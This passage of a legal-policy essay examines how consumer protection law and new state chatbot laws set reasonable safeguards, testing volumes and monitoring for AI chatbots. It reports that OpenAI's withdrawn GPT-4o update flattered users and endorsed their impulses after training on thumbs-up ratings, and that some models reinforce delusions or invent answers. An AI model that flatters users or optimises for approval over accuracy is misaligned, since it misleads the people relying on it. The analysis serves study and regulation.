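*Neovi* adds a third comparison, with rival products. The FTC's expert testified that large banks offered the same services as Qchex more cheaply and securely, and that PayPal and others offered similar ones. Qchex's benefit was therefore only what it provided beyond its competitors, which was very little. If one developer's model reinforced delusions in 36% of simulated conversations and another's did so in 2%, the first developer would have trouble arguing that the difference was unavoidable in a useful assistant. But the first developer's model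 may be much better at other things, such as chemistry or Portuguese.

Comparison with an industry norm has helped the FTC before. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells*, which followed *Neovi*, the defendant had carried out unauthorized payments while customers' banks reversed the charges at 10 to 20 times the rates generally permitted. The court found the practice unfair. The card and deposit systems had already set a tolerable rate, but nobody has set one for chatbots. The eighteenfold gap between the best and worst of the newest models in Transluce's test is similar in size, but it shows how far competitors differ from each other, not how far any of them exceeded an accepted limit.

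A whole-product comparison suits a claim that a company should not have sold the product at all, as Qchex perhaps should not have. When the complaint is about a missing test, warning or filter, as in most of the states' suits against OpenAI, the tractor decision supports the narrower comparison. A developer can answer such a complaint with evidence instead of a general appeal to usefulness, by trying the safeguard on a random share of its users for a few weeks. The trial would show how many ordinary conversations the safeguard spoiled, whether those users gave up or rephrased the question, and how many dangerous replies it stopped. A developer that ran such a trial and withheld the results would find it hard to argue that the safeguard was too burdensome.

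## What preventive measures an operator can reasonably be asked to take

An operator has to know which safeguards to consider before it can weigh them against their costs, and no federal rule lists them for chatbots. The closest substitute is what enforcers and legislators have asked of AI companies since 2025. They mostly had large developers and children in mind, so an operator like the shop in the refund example has to work out which requests make sense for it.

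### What enforcers and legislators have asked for

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general (2025) sent 16 demands to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The signers represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the same 42. California, Texas, Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska did not sign, and the last three later joined the October 2026 suits against OpenAI.

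The letter concerned "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter or agree with users to win their approval, and "delusional" outputs, which the attorneys general defined as false or likely to mislead the user. The shop's wrong answer about 30 days would count as delusional. The table groups all 16 demands by stage.

| Stage | What the attorneys general asked for | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | Policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, with training for the people who rate a model's replies; policies against manipulative design; safety decisions separate from revenue; named executives responsible for safety; protected channels for complaints | Mostly the developer, but an operator can name a responsible person and take complaints |
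| Before release | Safety tests; outside audits and evaluations; publication of test results; public reporting of training data and likely weak points | The developer for the model, the operator for its own use of it |
| In the conversation | A permanent warning on the screen where people type; no encouragement of drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents on children's accounts; replies suited to the user's age | Both |
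| After release | Published response times and an incident log; direct notice to users who saw harmful outputs; a protocol for alerting parents, police or health professionals | Whoever holds the chat logs |
| Withdrawal | Recall procedures with a proven record | The developer for the model, the operator for its chatbot |

The letter has no legal force of its own. The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026 and warned that inadequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws", but they did not estimate what any measure would cost or prevent.

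In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce their own age limits. The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The agency does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, so the public can't tell which answers it considered good enough.

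State laws impose duties on companies that offer companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. All but Hawaii's exempt chatbots that businesses use for their own purposes. California's first such law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), excludes a bot "used only for customer service", so it does not apply to the shop's bot. Companies it does cover have had to comply since January 2026, and an injured person can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

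In September 2026, California added a much more detailed law for children, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law". Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). In October, New York banned 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, effective January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

### Deciding whether to use a model at all

The cheapest safeguard is often not to use a model. If a shop's returns policy fits on half a page, the shop can answer most questions about returns by displaying the policy. A chatbot is worth having only if it saves customers and staff enough time to make up for its errors.

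For some tasks, legislators have largely decided what operators must prevent. Under SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat them, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Several states forbid companies to present a chatbot as a mental health professional, and Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado extends this ban to other professionals, such as dietitians and attorneys.

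For other tasks, an operator can ask whether anyone would notice a wrong answer before it did harm. A customer given the wrong delivery date finds out within days and usually loses little, but a pharmacy customer given a wrong answer about mixing two medicines may not find out until they are seriously ill. The operator should also ask whether it can afford enough tests to show that the error rate is low enough. If the pharmacy can tolerate only one dangerous answer in 100,000, the cost of testing alone may rule the project out.

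### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a chatbot fails at an unknown rate *p*, and the operator tests it with *n* independent questions. The chance that every answer is right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they are all right, the operator can rule out any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

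| Answers tested, with no failures | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Pieces Technologies would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a hallucination to support its advertised hallucination rate. A single failure raises the upper limit on the estimated rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of summaries tested, so a company that found one would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim.

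To pass a test that allows no failures, a company also needs a model that fails much less often than it claims. If the company claims a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the true rate is 1 in 300,000, the model still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 300,000-answer test. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 3 million.

Small tests also become misleading when a developer repeats them until a model passes. A model that errs 4% of the time has less than a 2% chance of answering all 100 questions on a test correctly. If the developer tries 20 revisions, none of which lowers the error rate, the chance that at least one passes is 29%. A developer that released that revision because it passed would wrongly believe the revision's error rate was below 3%. The developer should retest any passing revision on new questions.

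The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognize every failure. If they catch only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). With software that catches half the failures, 300,000 answers with no detected failure support a claim that at most 1 in 50,000 answers fails.

### Tests that look larger than they are

The rule of three applies only to independent questions that resemble real use. Suppose a shop's staff write 50 questions about returns and ask each one 200 times. All 10,000 answers are right, which seems to put the error rate below 0.03%. But suppose 2% of customers' wordings always produce a false answer. Even if the staff's 50 wordings are typical of customers', there is a 36% chance that they include none of that 2%. The true error rate would then be about 67 times the shop's upper estimate.

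Repeating a question reveals errors that occur by chance, but not errors that appear only when the question is worded differently. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, repeated trials with simulated patients usually gave the same result, so repeats can add very little. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per question and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the shop's 10,000 answers count as about 100 independent answers, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%.

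Random sampling from real questions can also miss a cluster of errors. A random 100 of the retailer's refund questions would include only one or two about gift cards, the kind its chatbot often got wrong, and the chatbot would have a 61% chance of getting all 100 right.

An operator should list the kinds of question it expects and test each kind separately. For each kind, 300 answers without an error would indicate an error rate below 1%. With 12 kinds, that is 3,600 answers, or 60 hours of checking at a minute each. Before launch, the operator can take the wording of test questions from old emails and phone transcripts, or let the chatbot draft replies for staff to approve before customers see them.

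To address the same weakness, SB 1119 requires an operator that relied only on public benchmarks to explain in its risk assessment why it ran no other tests.

### The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Even a large and realistic test can miss a problem that nobody checks for. OpenAI described an example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

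Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, as well as separate safety tests. Expert staff talked with the model in what the company called "vibe checks", and a small share of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

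OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked helpful but did harm in combination. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. Users tend to reward agreement, and together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

The user trial had the same flaw, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. Testing 100 times as many users would have given OpenAI the same wrong result with more confidence. In the formula above, *s* was close to zero.

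The attorneys general cited this episode in their letter, but not all their demands would have prevented it. They wanted companies to train the people whose ratings shape a model, but no company can train millions of users who click a thumbs-up button. Their demand for sycophancy tests before release would have helped.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when other results look good. It also promised to give more weight to its human testers, add a testing phase for volunteers, build sycophancy tests into its release process and announce even subtle changes.

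A shop can make the same mistake on a small scale if it chooses between two chatbots by the satisfaction ratings customers give at the end of each chat. A customer wrongly told that she has 30 days to return her boots is probably happier than one correctly told that she has 14, so the shop may pick the chatbot that gives more false answers.

### Limiting what the chatbot does

A narrow chatbot is easier to test because customers ask it fewer kinds of question. In California, its operator may also have a stronger argument that the companion chatbot laws don't apply. Those laws cover systems that can meet a user's social needs, whether or not the company designed them for companionship, and Eichen and Leong expect them to reach some general-purpose chatbots. A shop that lets its assistant discuss a customer's loneliness weakens its argument that the bot is "used only for customer service".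 The exemption for video game characters is more explicit. It applies only to bots that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation unrelated to the game.

Connecting the chatbot to the shop's own documents removes many errors, but it can also make the chatbot repeat mistakes in them. If the shop shortens its return period for full-price goods from 30 days to 21 and forgets to update the file the software reads, every customer who asks will get the same false answer. One test question is enough to find the error, but only if somebody asks it after the policy changes. A sensible routine is to rerun a short set of questions whenever the shop changes the policy, the instructions or the model.

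The shop can also stop the chatbot from promising things the shop does not control, such as refunds from a delivery company, and have it refuse tax or medical questions. If the chatbot refuses too much, customers will give up on it, so the shop should count unnecessary refusals as well as false answers.

### Warnings on the screen

The attorneys general asked for a warning that stays visible on the screen where people type. Under SB 1119, operators must periodically tell children, in age-appropriate language, that they are talking to an AI. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

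The shop could apply that last idea cheaply by showing several customers a wrong answer next to its warning and seeing whether they open the linked policy. If hardly any do, the warning is little reason to skip the other measures.

### Monitoring, correcting and compensating

The attorneys general wrote that after release "the onus falls on the company" to keep looking for harmful outputs and fixing them. A small random sample of conversations is enough to detect common errors. Suppose the retailer's staff read 500 refund answers a month, which takes about eight hours. If 0.5% of the answers are false, they will find two or three on average. If they investigate whenever they find six or more, they will raise a false alarm in about 4% of normal months. If the error rate rises to 2%, they will notice within the month 93% of the time.

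Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare harms. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, 500 random answers have a 0.5% chance of including one. The operator has to search for such answers with software that flags risky topics and make it easy for people to report them. SB 1119 requires a reporting channel that outsiders, such as teachers or doctors, can use.

Closer monitoring means companies read more private conversations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that looking for signs of suicidal thoughts may require an operator to analyse and keep sensitive mental health information, which could conflict with its privacy duties. This privacy concern is serious for a companion app but minor for a shop that checks what its chatbot said about boots.

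Finding an error early also lets the shop prevent the loss. If staff discover a wrong answer about sale returns within a week, they can email the customer while she still has time to send back the boots. If the 14 days have passed, the shop should accept the return anyway. Accepting all 300 late returns in a month would cost it about $18,000 at the earlier average, less whatever it makes by reselling the goods. That expense would give the shop a financial reason to fix the chatbot, as EFF wanted the law to do.

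An operator can do this only if it keeps its logs and can match them to customers. Many people use a shop's chatbot without logging in, so the shop can't email them. It could let them ask for a copy of the conversation, or promise on the page to honour whatever the chatbot tells them about returns. With that promise, customers would have little need to check the chatbot's answers about returns, although the shop would have to exclude people who tricked it into an absurd offer.

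The developer of a general-purpose assistant can notify users, as the attorneys general asked, but it rarely knows who acted on a bad answer or what they lost, so compensation would usually have to wait for a complaint.

### Withdrawing a chatbot or model

A developer can recall a model much faster than a carmaker can recall a car. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Recall is much harder if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer can't delete other people's copies.

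An operator can switch off its chatbot in minutes if it still has a phone line, a staffed inbox or a clear policy page. If it has dismissed the staff who used to answer questions, it will be tempted to leave a faulty chatbot running. The operator should decide in advance what would make it switch the chatbot off, such as six false answers in the monthly sample, and give one named person the authority to do so. The Rite Aid order also includes a duty to shut down an inaccurate system.

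A new owner can remove limits that an operator adopted voluntarily. Character.AI had restricted minors' use of some features before it went bankrupt in October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general warned that these limits were incomplete, that nothing required the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them.

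### Dividing the duties between developer and operator

The companion chatbot laws put most duties on the business that makes the chatbot available to users, regardless of who built the model. A start-up that rents a model for a companion app must assess the risks to children although it can't see how the developer trained the model. The American Innovators Network objected that SB 1119 imposes disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The legislature partly addressed this objection by letting one assessment cover a set of comparable chatbots and by accepting similar enough assessments made under other laws.

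In consumer protection law generally, it is sensible to give each duty to the company that can most easily find and fix the error. If a model tends to flatter users or guess when unsure, the same flaw appears in thousands of businesses' chatbots, and the developer can test for it once and correct it in training. If a shop's chatbot misquotes its returns policy, the shop is responsible. Both companies share responsibility when a model invents an answer that the shop's documents don't contain, because the developer could have trained it to decline and the shop could have found the problem by asking about something the documents don't cover.

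This division works only if developers and operators share information. A developer should tell operators about weaknesses it has measured, such as frequent mistakes with dates, and warn them before it changes a model, because the change makes their tests out of date. Operators should report serious errors back. A developer that knew of a weakness and hid it should bear more of the blame than an operator that ran sensible tests and missed it. A contract that disclaims all of the developer's responsibility for accuracy may determine which company pays the other, but it doesn't reduce what either owes the customer.

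The FTC has so far charged the businesses that deal with consumers, but its 2025 orders went both to such businesses and to companies that supply their technology. Recipients included Snap, which had built its chatbot on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI.

### What makes a measure reasonable

A safeguard that is worth its cost on its own may not be worth it once a cheaper one is in place. Sending the shop's 2,000 uncertain questions to staff was worth its $8,000 cost when it prevented 260 wrong answers. Suppose the shop first displays the written policy with every answer about returns, for a few hundred dollars, and this removes 80% of the wrong answers. Sending the same 2,000 questions to staff would then prevent only 52 wrong answers, a benefit of $3,120, and would still cost $8,000. An enforcer who judged each measure separately would demand both. The shop should start with the measure that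 prevents the most harm per dollar and recalculate the benefit of the others after adding each one.

Enforcers could avoid some of these arguments by setting a maximum error rate and letting the company choose how to meet it. Meta accepted such limits in its August 2026 settlement with the states over social media. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, the judgment contains numerical accuracy ceilings for Meta's age checks. Both sides can count mistakes in these checks because each person has one correct age. A ceiling could also work for answers about refunds, which are right or wrong, but not for advice about a marriage, which has no single correct answer.

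The standard should rise as safeguards get cheaper. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for not having radio receivers that would have warned of a storm, although most tug companies had not adopted them. By the same reasoning, an operator can't justify using an old model merely because its competitors still do. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, so a company that kept offering GPT-4o to people in crisis would need a good reason.

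Legislators' expectations have also changed quickly. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the sponsors of SB 243 replaced outside audits with self-reporting before the bill passed in 2025. Eleven months later, SB 1119 brought back outside audits for companies that allow child users.

This doesn't mean an operator must adopt every new model at once. Switching costs money and can introduce new errors, as OpenAI's update did. SB 1119 requires a fresh assessment for a "new or substantially modified" chatbot. That rule is workable for other operators too, if they also review an unchanged chatbot every year or so.

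Companies worry that their own tests will become evidence against them. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode as an admission that such behaviour raises safety concerns, and the Florida Attorney General has quoted other OpenAI publications in the state's complaint. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove earlier fault, but that rule doesn't usually cover the test results that led to the repair.

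A company with test records is usually better off if it acted on them. A shop that found 30 wrong answers in 1,000, displayed its policy and tested again has good evidence of care. A shop that did nothing about the results is in the worst position. One that never tested can't safely rely on not having known about the errors, because liability often depends on what a company should have known.

The amount of testing needed to find an error helps determine which preventive measures are reasonable. If a shop's chatbot gives false answers about sale returns 3% of the time, asking it 100 questions on the subject has a 95% chance of revealing at least one. The shop could do this in an afternoon, so it should have known about the problem. If a company's chatbot fails once in 100,000 answers, the company could test 10,000 and still have a 90% chance of finding no errors. Its ignorance is much easier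 to excuse, unless users had been complaining.

Connecticut's law could discourage testing. Tobey and colleagues explain that it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A model that chooses its words by chance is capable of almost anything at some tiny rate. A company that found one harmful reply in 300,000 tests would have proved that its chatbot was capable of producing it, while a company that ran 300 tests would probably have found nothing. Under California's phrase, "reasonable measures to prevent", more thorough testing counts in a company's favor. SB 1119 also makes an audit report confidential once the state attorney general obtains it. Auditors can therefore describe failures frankly without revealing them to competitors, but parents can't read the report either.
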